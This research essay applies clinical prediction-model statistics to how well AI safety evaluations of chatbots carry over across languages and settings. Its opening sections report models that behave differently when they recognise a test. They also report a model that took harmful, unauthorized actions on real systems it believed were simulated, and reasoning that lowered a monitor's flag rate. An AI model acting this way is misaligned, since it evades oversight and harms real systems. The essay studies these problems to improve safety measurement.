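An X-ray model gives the same prediction for an image whether the image comes from a study or from a patient in the next room. A language model may pick up signs that it is in a test and behave differently because of them. Suppose it treats a share r of test runs as tests, misbehaves at rate a in those runs, and misbehaves at rate b in the rest. The measured rate is

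r × a + (1 − r) × b

Here are two invented models that each treat 80% of test runs as tests:

| Model | Misbehavior when it recognizes a test (a) | Misbehavior otherwise (b) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 12% | 2% | 10% |

Models A and B both score 10% on the test, but if neither ever mistakes real use for a test, A will misbehave in 30% of real cases and B in 2%. Testing more prompts of the same kind would only make the 10% estimate more precise.

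Researchers mostly worry about models like A, which behave well because they recognize a test. In Anthropic's simulated security exercises, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 looked more like B, taking severely harmful actions only in runs where they had written, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. A model like B is still dangerous if it mistakes real systems for simulated ones. If it made that mistake in 80% of real cases, it would misbehave in 10% of all real cases.

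Knowing which runs a model treated as tests would help, but its written reasoning doesn't reliably show this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited Claude Opus 4.6 using a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. They found cases in which the model appeared to treat a situation as a test without saying so. Such cases may become more common, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

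A model may also say it is in a test when that belief isn't what drives its behavior. In its first report on the incidents, in July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The company later edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, and reran the model from that point. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased toward conclusions that let it continue. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the same model took unauthorized actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

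A model's reasoning can also mislead an LLM judge that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

Researchers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. They can also rerun the same episode, changing one clue that it is a test each time, as Anthropic did. These reruns come closer to showing what drives the model's behavior than asking the model does, but they cover only the clues that researchers think to change.

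### A comparison with the hip-fracture model

A good test result can depend on something other than the ability the test is supposed to measure. For example, the c-statistic of a hip-fracture model described by Van Calster and colleagues fell from 0.78 to 0.52 after researchers matched both the patients and hospital details such as scanner and order priority.

A chatbot's safe behavior may likewise depend on features that happen to be common in safety tests, such as a chat format, an obviously harmful request or the name Claude. Researchers can use matching to check this by giving a chatbot the same harmful request with and without tools, or under two different names. If its responses differ greatly, the earlier result depended partly on the setup.

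The comparison has several limits. The researchers got the 0.52 after deliberately removing clues that would still be useful wherever doctors send suspected fractures to the same scanners, so it doesn't estimate how the model would perform at another hospital. By contrast, a test that finds an agent misbehaving in a new setting directly measures its behavior there. Hospitals also record the scanner and order priority for each X-ray, but no one has a complete list of the signs by which a language model can recognize a test. Finally, an agent's early actions change what it sees later, so a single mistaken assumption can affect hours of work, whereas a prediction about one X-ray doesn't change the next image.

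### Changing the language and the use together

Bean and colleagues accepted only participants who spoke English, and neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Anthropic compared languages. Researchers can't simply add the effect of a new language to the effect of a new use, because the two may interact. Here are invented rates of harmful behavior:

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2% | 4% |
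| Agent | 6% | ? |

Harmful behavior is twice as common in Hausa as in English, and three times as common in agents as in chat. If the two effects were independent, the 2% rate in English chat would imply a rate of 2% × 2 × 3 = 12% for agents in Hausa. The actual rate could be much higher if the agent misinterprets a Hausa instruction that limits what it may do. It could be lower if the agent's Hausa is so poor that it rarely completes a task, but that would reflect non-engagement rather than safety. Only testing the agent in Hausa would show the actual rate and the reason for it.

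Two studies from earlier sections partly address this question. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* covers both tools and languages, but its results for Igbo and Swahili changed when the answers were translated before labeling. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* compared medical answers in English and Hausa, but it scored only the answers. To learn whether Hausa speakers would make safe decisions with those answers, researchers would need to repeat the British trial with Hausa-speaking participants.

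## Measuring how much safety varies between sites

Researchers who test a chatbot in several languages or countries often report the average result. A company that wants to launch the chatbot somewhere new also needs to know how far its result might be from that average. An average of 5% unsafe answers over ten languages could mean 5% in every language, or 1% in nine and 41% in the tenth.

### What an average hides

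In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) tested eight models that predict which hospital patients will die, using data from 18 countries. One model, based on age, oxygen level and two blood tests, was almost perfectly calibrated on average across nine groups of patients, with 0.96 actual deaths for each predicted one. But the 95% prediction interval ran from 0.21 to 4.28, so a new hospital might see about a fifth of the predicted deaths or more than four times as many.

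Averages can hide differences between languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two models on the same prompts in English and 11 other languages. One model refused unsafe prompts about equally often in most languages, but it refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and 13.0% to 23.7% in the others. A single safety score that combined both kinds of prompt would have hidden this difference. In *IndicSafe*, agreement between safety verdicts on the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages was only 12.8%, though some of the disagreement may come from the judge that gave the verdicts.

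An average over several published studies is even harder to interpret. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* warns that overall attack success rates often mix the effect of language with those of the prompts, the model and the attacker's budget.

### Random-effects meta-analysis

Medical statisticians measure variation between sites with a random-effects meta-analysis. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, describe a model with two layers. Each site has a true result, and these results vary around a mean with variance τ² (tau squared). The measured result at each site differs from the true one by sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Ten languages with the same true rate would still give different measured rates, so researchers have to estimate how much of the spread comes from differences in the true rates.

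The method produces two intervals that are easy to confuse. Here are de Jong and colleagues' results for the COVID-19 model mentioned earlier, which uses a patient's age and history of hypertension and heart disease, from 24 groups of patients:

| Measure | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Actual deaths per predicted death | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.23 to 1.89 |

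The confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average. The whole interval is below 1, so they can be fairly sure that the model predicts too many deaths on average. The prediction interval, which gives the likely range for a new hospital, extends well above 1, so the model probably predicts too few deaths at some hospitals.

Testing more sites narrows the confidence interval around the average but doesn't make the sites more alike. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) pooled results for QRISK2 from 364 British general practices. The average c-statistic was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.826 to 0.833, but the prediction interval ran from 0.76 to 0.88.

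A random-effects average also prevents one large site from dominating. Each site's weight is 1 / (its sampling variance + τ²), so when τ² is large, a site with thousands of cases counts for little more than a site with hundreds. One Mexican database supplied 28,176 of the roughly 47,000 patients in the COVID-19 study, so a simple average over patients would mostly have reflected results in Mexico. Similarly, an average over all of a chatbot's conversations could mostly reflect its behavior in English.

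### A worked example with GPT-5.4

*XL-SafetyBench*, which tested models with disguised harmful requests in ten countries, published enough data to try the method. These are the results for GPT-5.4, with 450 prompts per country:

| Country | Attack success rate | Logit | Sampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 63.8% | 0.567 | 0.0096 |
| Japan | 58.0% | 0.323 | 0.0091 |
| France | 52.9% | 0.116 | 0.0089 |
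| Spain | 50.2% | 0.008 | 0.0089 |
| India | 48.7% | −0.052 | 0.0089 |
| South Korea | 45.3% | −0.189 | 0.0090 |
| Indonesia | 42.0% | −0.323 | 0.0091 |
| US | 40.4% | −0.389 | 0.0092 |
| Germany | 36.2% | −0.567 | 0.0096 |
| Türkiye | 33.8% | −0.672 | 0.0099 |

The calculation has six steps:

1. Convert each rate p to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)).
2. Calculate each country's sampling variance, 1 / (n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of prompts.
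3. Estimate τ². The ten logits have a variance of 0.152, and sampling error accounts for an average of 0.009, which leaves τ² = 0.143.
4. Average the logits. Here the weights are almost equal, so an ordinary average will do. It is −0.118, which converts back to 47%.
5. Calculate the confidence interval. The standard error of the average is √(0.152 / 10) = 0.123, and the multiplier for ten sites is 2.262 (from the t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom). The interval is −0.118 ± 2.262 × 0.123, or 40% to 54%.
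6. Calculate the prediction interval by adding τ² to the squared standard error: −0.118 ± 2.262 × √(0.143 + 0.123²), or 27% to 69%.

An older version of the formula uses eight degrees of freedom and gives 26% to 69%. Treating the 4,500 prompts as one large sample would have given 47%, with a confidence interval of 45.7% to 48.6% that contains none of the ten countries' measured rates.

Logits matter most when rates are low. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 21.1% of the time in the UAE and between 1.8% and 7.1% elsewhere. A prediction interval calculated from these percentages would run from −7% to 19%, which includes impossible negative rates. With logits, it runs from 1% to 20%. The center of this interval is 4.7%, lower than the plain average of 5.9%, because averaging logits gives the rate in a typical country and reduces the influence of one very high rate.

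Many meta-analyses also report I², the share of the variation in measured results that comes from true differences rather than chance. For GPT-5.4, I² is 94%. Siemens and colleagues warn that people often misread I² as the amount of variation. With 45 prompts per country instead of 450, I² would fall to about 61%, even if the true differences between countries stayed the same.

They also recommend estimating what share of comparable sites would exceed a threshold that matters. For example, a meta-analysis of exercise programs for people with heart failure found an average improvement in quality of life, but Siemens and colleagues estimate that the benefit would be large enough to matter in only 65% of comparable studies. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 suggests that these attacks would succeed more than half the time in about 39% of comparable countries, and more than 60% of the time in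 about 11%.

### What the interval assumes

The 27% to 69% interval applies only to countries comparable to the ten in the test, which were not a random sample. The researchers chose them for variety in culture and language, but also looked for regions where companies were developing local language models. They acknowledge that the selection overrepresents Western Europe relative to South Asia, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. None of the ten countries is in Africa or Latin America, so the interval is a poor guide to GPT-5.4's safety in Hausa in Nigeria.

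Clinical studies have the same problem when the participating hospitals have a special interest in a disease. In *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, Wynants, Kent and colleagues (2019) reviewed 50 studies that built prediction models with data from several centers. Of these, 23 didn't describe what kinds of centers took part, and 39 ignored differences between centers in their analysis.

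Each country in *XL-SafetyBench* also had its own prompts, so τ² includes differences in how hard the attacks were to resist. If the Japanese attacks happened to be harder to resist than the German ones, the interval would be too wide as a measure of how the model's safety varies. Differences in the judge's accuracy between languages would also affect τ². Using the same prompts everywhere would remove the differences in attack difficulty, but the formula would then understate the uncertainty in the average, as it does with MultiJail's translated prompts.

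The 450 prompts per country are not independent either, because they consist of 150 requests, each disguised in three ways. This hardly matters here because the differences between countries are much larger than the sampling error. Even if the three versions of a request always got the same result, leaving 150 independent prompts per country, the prediction interval would be 28% to 67%. In a test with 50 prompts per country, related prompts could have a much greater effect.

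Finally, every attack in the test had already worked on an older model. The interval therefore predicts how often similarly selected attacks would succeed in a new country, but it does not estimate how often ordinary users there would get harmful answers.

Results can also vary within a country. *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* (Snell, Allotey and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 models that predict this dangerous pregnancy condition on 11 groups of women, all in the UK. Calibration varied a lot between the groups. Safety may likewise differ between dialects of Hindi, or between Hindi and India's other languages, and a single rate for India based on Hindi prompts would not show this.

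### Leaving out one site at a time

Researchers can check whether results carry over to a new site by treating each existing site as if it were new, a method called internal–external cross-validation. The developers of ISARIC 4C left out each of nine British regions in turn and tested the model on the omitted region.

Leaving out one hospital at a time is a stricter test than leaving out individual patients. *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (2024) explains that leaving out one patient at a time overstates how well a model will perform at new hospitals, because other patients from the same hospital remain in the training data. A random split of multilingual prompts has the same weakness, since Hausa prompts will end up in both the training and the test data.

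In *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021) used the method to choose between models of heart failure. They had records of 871,687 people from 225 general practices in England. Two of their eight models used the same eight facts about each patient, but one simply added up the effects, while the other also allowed for curved relationships and interactions between the facts. These are the averages over the left-out practices, with 95% prediction intervals:

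| Model | Number of coefficients | c-statistic | Actual cases per predicted case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 8 | 0.808 (0.756 to 0.852) | 0.950 (0.640 to 1.408) |
| Complex | 66 | 0.806 (0.744 to 0.856) | 0.935 (0.572 to 1.530) |

The complex model was no better on average than the simple one, and its performance varied more between practices. This would be a good reason to choose the simple model for new practices.

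The developer of a guard classifier could do the same with languages. To see how the guard would handle Hausa as a new language, the developer would train it and choose its threshold using only texts in the other languages, then measure its discrimination and calibration on the Hausa texts. The developer would repeat this for every language and pool the results with a random-effects meta-analysis.

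The guard must not use anything that a new language would lack. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) describes this problem for a model with a separate adjustment for each hospital. The researchers had no adjustment for the 20 hospitals they had left out, so they used only the part of the model that all hospitals shared to make predictions there. Similarly, a guard with a separate threshold for each language would need a common threshold for new languages.

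Outside researchers can't retrain a finished chatbot without Hausa, so they can only leave languages or countries out of their own analysis and check whether the remaining sites would have predicted the missing one. For GPT-5.4, leaving out the UAE gives a prediction interval of 28% to 64% for the attack success rate, based on the other nine countries. The UAE's actual rate, 63.8%, is at the upper end. For Grok 4.20, leaving out the US gives an interval of 18% to 54%, but attacks succeeded only 3.1% of the time there.

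The result for Grok suggests that the US, the only English-language site, isn't comparable to the other nine. To predict safety in a new language, researchers should probably leave English out of the average and report it separately.

Researchers may also need to leave out whole language families. If a test includes Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, leaving out only Hindi shows how well results carry over to a language with close relatives in the data, while leaving out all three better indicates how well they might carry over to a language without any. Similarity in script matters too. Tajik is a form of Persian, but people in Tajikistan write it in Cyrillic, so a model that handles Persian well may still have trouble with it. Researchers could therefore repeat the test, each time leaving out all the languages that share a script.

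### Too few sites, or too many similar ones

Prediction intervals are unreliable when there are only a few sites, because so few are not enough to estimate how much sites vary. Suppose a team had tested GPT-5.4 only in Germany, Türkiye and the US. The calculation would give an interval of 25% to 51%, which excludes the actual rates in France, Japan and the UAE. If the team had chosen the UAE instead of Germany, the interval would be 3% to 95%, which is too wide to be useful.

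In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) tested prediction intervals on simulated data. With seven studies and substantial variation, most methods produced 95% intervals that covered only about 80% to 90% of the true results on average. One method, the parametric bootstrap, came close to 95% on average with very few studies. But with five studies, most of its intervals covered more than 99% of the true results, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. A researcher with a single interval can't tell which kind it is. The coverage of individual intervals was reliably close to 95% only with very many studies, such as 100.

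Few safety tests will cover 100 languages, so researchers should treat an interval based on ten as a rough guide. They can still list each site's result, which requires no assumptions about how untested sites vary.

Adding closely related languages to a test helps less than adding unrelated ones. In a test in Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Catalan, Galician and Hausa, the first five are Romance languages and may give similar results. The standard formula treats all six as independent, so it can make the average look too certain and the variation too small.

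With enough languages, researchers can estimate the variation between language families separately from the variation within them. Suppose a chatbot typically gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful prompts, and that τ² is 0.30 between families and 0.05 between languages in the same family. If the averages were known exactly, the prediction interval for a new language would be 7% to 15% in a tested family that averages 10%, and 3% to 26% in an untested family. A company that had tested its product in Spanish and Portuguese could use the first interval for Galician, but would need the second for Hausa, which belongs to a different family.

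### Reporting the worst site

A prediction interval is for places no one has tested. A company that plans to launch GPT-5.4 in the UAE should pay more attention to the 63.8% measured there than to the average or the interval. Reports should therefore give each site's result and put the worst one next to the average so readers don't miss it.

Some medical researchers leave out the average when results vary too much. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of research on shortness of breath, gave no pooled average if the prediction interval was wider than 10%. GPT-5.4's results vary too much to report an average by that standard.

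The worst result in a group is partly bad luck. If GPT-5.4's true rate were 47% in all ten countries, the highest measured rate would typically be about 58% with 50 prompts per country. With 450 prompts per country it would be about 51%, so chance can't explain the UAE's 63.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the UAE's rate is about 59% to 68% if the prompts are independent. When samples are small, researchers should test the worst site again with new prompts before concluding it is unusually unsafe.

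The worst site in a test is also unlikely to be the worst one anywhere. If an eleventh country is comparable to the ten already tested, it has a 1 in 11 chance of having a higher true rate than all of them. If a company launches in 20 such countries, the chance that at least one will be worse than all ten is two in three.

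## Explaining the differences and predicting results at an untested site

A prediction interval gives a likely range for the result at a new site, but it doesn't explain why sites differ or show where in that range a particular site will fall. A chatbot may give more unsafe answers in one country because people there send it riskier prompts, or because it handles the same kinds of prompts worse. Safety training in the local language might improve how the chatbot handles prompts, but it won't change which prompts people send.

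### Separating case mix from behavior

Clinical researchers face the same question when a model's discrimination falls at new hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 cardiovascular models, whose median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in their original data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics (case mix) raised the 0.64 to 0.68, so about a third of the fall (0.04 of 0.12) seems to have come from the new patients being more alike and therefore harder to rank by risk. The new data came from clinical trials, which often enroll a narrower range of people than other studies, so case mix may explain less of the fall elsewhere.

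The calculation is simpler for a rate of unsafe answers. Here are invented results for a chatbot that receives plain harmful requests and disguised ones:

| | Plain prompts | Disguised prompts | Unsafe answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 90% of prompts, 2% unsafe | 10% of prompts, 20% unsafe | 3.8% |
| Prediction for the new site | 60% of prompts, 2% unsafe | 40% of prompts, 20% unsafe | 9.2% |
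| Result at the new site | 60% of prompts, 5% unsafe | 40% of prompts, 30% unsafe | 15.0% |

The predicted failure rate of 9.2% combines the new site's mix of prompts with the original site's failure rates. The overall rate rose by 11.2 percentage points, from 3.8% at the original site to 15.0% at the new one. Of that rise, 5.4 points came from the mix (9.2 − 3.8) and 5.8 from behavior (15.0 − 9.2).

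The split depends on the order of the steps. With the new failure rates and the old mix, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%, so behavior would account for 3.7 points and the mix for 7.5. Both splits are correct, because a larger share of disguised prompts raises the overall failure rate more when the chatbot handles them worse. Changing the mix first is more useful for forecasting, since researchers can calculate the 9.2% before anyone has judged an answer at the new site.

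A chatbot can even improve on every kind of prompt and still have a higher overall failure rate. If it failed on only 1.5% of plain prompts and 15% of disguised ones at the new site, the overall rate would be 6.9%, compared with 3.8% at the original site. A developer who saw only the overall rates might retrain a chatbot that had become safer on both kinds of prompt.

The 5.8 points assigned to behavior are a remainder, so they include anything the researchers didn't measure. The judge may raise more false alarms at the new site, or people there may use cleverer disguises. Dividing the disguised prompts into finer types would show how much of the remainder comes from a harder mix. Translated benchmarks such as MultiJail keep the mix constant by using the same requests in every language, but they can't show how much the mix matters in real use.

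A real change in behavior can come from poorer recognition of harm or from a different threshold for refusing. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with access to tools still had plenty of internal information about whether a request was harmful, but refused at a different threshold. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) draw a similar conclusion about low-resource languages, but Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik point to poorer recognition.

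### Weighting the original results to match a new site

Two types of prompt are easy to handle by hand, but real prompts differ in topic, intent, length, tone and much else. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, describe a method for this situation. It is meant for a hospital that knows the characteristics of its own patients but not their outcomes, and has both for patients elsewhere (the source). The method has three steps:

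1. Combine the records from the source and the target hospital, and fit a model that estimates the probability that a patient with given characteristics came from the target.
2. Weight each source patient by the odds of belonging to the target, which is the probability of coming from the target divided by the probability of coming from the source.
3. Calculate the prediction model's average error on the source patients, using these weights.

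The invented chatbot shows why this works. Suppose researchers tested 1,000 prompts at the original site and have another 1,000 from the new site without judged answers. Disguised prompts make up 10% of the first set and 40% of the second, so each disguised prompt in the first set gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.10 = 4. Each plain prompt gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.90 ≈ 0.67. The original test had 20 failures on disguised prompts and 18 on plain ones, so the weighted rate is

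(20 × 4 + 18 × 0.67) / 1,000 ≈ 9.2%

This matches the earlier prediction. But weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on 100 disguised prompts. By a standard approximation, the weighted test provides about as much information as 500 unweighted prompts.

Researchers need to include only the characteristics that go with a higher or lower error rate. Steingrimsson and colleagues call these prediction error modifiers, and disguise is one in this example. If message length made no difference to the failure rate, researchers wouldn't need to adjust for it at a site with longer messages.

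Weighting is in one respect less suited to chatbots than to hospitals, because a hospital may wait years for outcomes, while a researcher with prompts from a new country can get the chatbot's answers the same day. Reliable judgments of those answers are harder to get, so weighting is most useful when no qualified person can judge them, or when privacy rules let a company share only the proportion of prompts on each topic.

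### What has to be true for the weights to work

Weighting assumes that cases with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of the outcome in the source and the target (equal risk), and that every kind of case at the target also occurs in the source (overlap).

A selection diagram helps researchers decide whether equal risk is plausible. They draw arrows from causes to effects, then add a marker pointing to each variable that differs between the two populations. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts cardiovascular disease from smoking and the use of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. In the target population, fewer people smoke and doctors prescribe fewer statins, so the markers point to smoking and statins. If no other cause of the disease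 differs, a smoker on statins has the same risk in both places and the predictions carry over. If the target population also has worse air pollution, a marker points to the disease too, and weighting by smoking and statins isn't enough.

In a diagram for a chatbot, arrows would run from topic, intent and wording to the answer. Suppose a bank and a school use the same chatbot, in English, with the same system prompt and filters. Their users ask about different things, but the chatbot should treat the same message the same way at both sites. The markers therefore point only to topic and intent. A developer can reasonably use results from the bank to predict the rate at the school, as long as the bank's customers sometimes ask the kinds of question that students ask.

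Weighting, however, cannot show whether a chatbot behaves differently in a new language. Suppose a developer has judged answers in English, Spanish and Hindi and wants to predict the rate in Hausa. If the developer counts language as a characteristic, there is no overlap, because none of the judged answers is to a Hausa prompt and so there are none to weight. If the developer leaves language out, Hausa and English prompts on the same topic do overlap, but the calculation then assumes that the chatbot treats them alike, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

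The developer could create some overlap by describing each language in terms of features such as its script, its family and how much of its text was in the training data. Hausa would then share some features with the tested languages. But the developer would have to assume that these features capture everything about a language that affects safety, and a test of ten languages provides only ten examples for learning their effects. Some obvious features are also poor predictors, as the number of native speakers was in Ivanova's tests.

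A developer who can't make an exact prediction may still be able to calculate a range. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard theory only determines whether an exact answer exists, and that even when one does, researchers can't calculate it without data from the target. They instead assume a limit on how far the target can differ from the source and use it to calculate a range. A much simpler version works for the invented chatbot. If its failure rate on each type of prompt at the new site is between half and three times the original rate, the overall rate must be between 4.6% and 27.6%. The true rate of 15% falls inside this range only because the assumed limits were wide enough.

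### Why clinical models so often fail elsewhere

Medical experience gives little reason to assume equal risk. Homer Warner's 1961 model, the first to calculate the probability of a disease from a patient's symptoms, failed when other researchers tried it on outside data, and the problem persists after sixty years of better statistics.

Some failures come from avoidable mistakes, such as overfitting, or from a different definition of the outcome at the new hospital. Others come from using a model to answer the wrong question. A 1997 model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die in hospital gave those with asthma a lower risk. This was correct under the usual care, because doctors often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but using the prediction to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous.

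Other causes are part of how hospitals produce data. A model's inputs are test results rather than the disease itself, and they depend on which tests a doctor ordered, when the doctor ordered them, and what equipment the hospital owns. The doctor's choices contain information, since a blood test on a weekend may mean that someone was worried. A powerful model will use such patterns, as the hip-fracture model seems to have done, but they differ between hospitals. Removing them would make the model more stable, but could make it much less accurate at the hospital where it worked.

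Mistranslations and inconsistent judges are avoidable problems in safety tests, and researchers should rule them out before concluding that a chatbot is less safe in some language. But the prompts in a test also depend on things that vary by site, such as who volunteers to share conversations and what people feel able to ask. If Nigerian volunteers leave out their most sensitive questions and Canadian volunteers don't, matching the prompts by topic won't make the two sets comparable.

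### Whether discrimination or calibration should change

Case mix doesn't affect every measure of performance equally. Van Amsterdam (2025) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that its influence depends on whether a model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects.

Prognosis usually means predicting effects from causes, as when doctors use age and cholesterol to predict a future heart attack. Another clinic may see older patients, but a patient of a given age and cholesterol level should have the same risk there. Calibration therefore stays the same, while discrimination changes because the patients are more or less alike. Diagnosis usually means inferring causes from effects, as when doctors use chest pain to detect a heart attack in progress. When the case mix changes, a larger or smaller share of patients is having a heart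 attack. Chest pain remains just as common among those patients, so discrimination stays the same, but the predicted probabilities are now too low or too high.

van Amsterdam tested part of this on the Tufts registry of cardiovascular models, using 1,170 validations of 342 models. The relative change in the c-statistic had about eight times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the registry had no usable figures on calibration.

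The theory also helps to interpret EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model whose calibration got much worse over ten years while its discrimination held up. In a prognostic model, a change in case mix alone should affect discrimination but not calibration, so something other than the measured mix of patients, such as surgery or aftercare, had probably changed.

A guard classifier could fit either pattern, because it depends on what "harmful" means in its data. If the label records what a user intended, the intention came first and led to the text, so the guard works from effect to cause, as in diagnosis. If the label records how a person judged the text after reading it, the text led to the label, and the guard resembles a prognostic model. Here is an invented guard that gives only three scores and is perfectly calibrated at its original site:

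| Site | c-statistic | Harmful share of texts scored 10% | Harmful share of texts scored 50% | Harmful share of texts scored 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site, half of texts harmful | 0.88 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| More borderline texts, judged by the same standard | 0.64 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Only 5% of texts harmful, otherwise similar | 0.88 | 0.6% | 5% | 32% |

At the site with more borderline texts, the guard is much worse at separating harmful from benign texts, but its scores are still correct, so retraining it because of the lower c-statistic would be a mistake. At the site with few harmful texts, two-thirds of the texts scored 90% are benign, a serious problem that the c-statistic doesn't show.

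Most safety datasets use labels from people or models that read the text, which makes a guard look more like a prognostic model. But harmful intent also shapes how people write, and the share of harmful texts can differ greatly between a public chatbot and a school's, as with a diagnostic model. A developer could find out which kind of model the guard resembles more by comparing two sites that use the same language, product and labeling rules. It resembles a prognostic model if its scores stay accurate while its c-statistic changes, and a diagnostic model if its c-statistic stays the same while its scores become less accurate.

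A comparison between languages can't test the theory, because the guard may misread Hausa and give the same message a different score. Both discrimination and calibration can then fail, and the theory makes no prediction for that case.

Neither pattern is guaranteed, even within one language. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) gives a numerical example in which 80% of people with a positive marker develop a disease in a new population. Assuming that a positive marker carries the same risk as before leads to a prediction of 75%. Assuming that the marker's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and adjusting for how common the disease is, leads to a prediction of 85%. Both predictions are wrong because several causes of the disease became more common at once.

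### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

Instead of comparing sites two at a time, researchers can estimate the effects of the model, the prompt and the language together. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* does this with item response theory, which testing agencies use to separate how able a student is from how hard a question is. In this case, the AI models are the students and the harmful prompts are the questions. The probability of a safe response is

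P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is the function that converts any number into a probability, as in logistic regression. The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder prompts in general are in this language |
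| τ | How much harder this particular prompt is in this language, beyond γ |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. Suppose α is 2, θ is 2 and β is 0.5. The chance of a safe response in English is then σ(2 × [2 − 0.5]), or 95%. In another language, where δ is −0.3, γ is 0.2 and τ is 0.5, the chance is σ(2 × [1.7 − 1.2]), or 73%. If τ were zero, it would be 88%, so more than half of the drop is specific to this prompt. A developer should therefore check the prompt's translation before attributing the drop to the model or the language.

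The researchers sent the 315 MultiJail requests, in ten languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They tested 61 configurations of these models, varying the settings that control how random the responses are, and ran each prompt ten times in each configuration. The resulting 1.9 million or so responses come from only 315 requests and 16 models, most of them small or fast versions such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 judged the responses. In a sample of 300, it agreed with one human evaluator on 93% and with another on 97%, although the evaluators relied on Google Translate for several of the languages.

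If every prompt is harder in Swahili, the extra difficulty could belong to γ in the formula or be spread over the τ values of all the prompts, and more data can't show which is correct. To separate the two, the researchers chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave alike in every language and assumed their τ was close to zero. They also assumed that most other prompts had a small τ.

They tested the choice of anchors on simulated data where they knew the right answer. When half of the prompts were harder in other languages, all by the same amount, 60% of the chosen anchors were wrong, compared with 50% if they had been picked at random. In simulations that resembled the real data, between 3% and 27% of the anchors were wrong. The values of γ are therefore less certain than you would expect from the number of responses.

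The analysis also treats safety as a single ability, because models that handled one type of harm safely generally did the same with the others. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues needed three abilities to describe 192 models on eight benchmarks: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Some of those benchmarks test truthfulness or over-refusal. MultiJail contains mainly harmful requests, so it is unlikely to reveal more than one kind of safety, and a high θ shouldn't be read as evidence that a model is honest.

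### Models that do worst in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Grok models that didn't reason before answering gave unsafe responses to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. For those that did reason, the figures were 10.0% and 6.8%.

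Incoherent replies don't explain this result. The researchers used another model to find responses in which Grok had failed to understand the prompt. Removing them changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

The prompts may be part of the reason, since people wrote them in English and a trick that works in English may fail when translated. But GPT models received the same prompts and often showed the opposite pattern, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest, without direct evidence, that some safety filters may react more readily to low-resource languages. "Less safe in low-resource languages" is a poor rule for predicting how a particular model will behave.

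### How much mistranslation matters

Some large values of τ came from errors in the benchmark. The largest in Bengali was for a request for help hot-wiring a car without setting off the alarm. The Bengali version asks how to heat the car. The judge marked 57% of the responses as unsafe, although explaining how to warm up a car is harmless. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about secretly drinking it.

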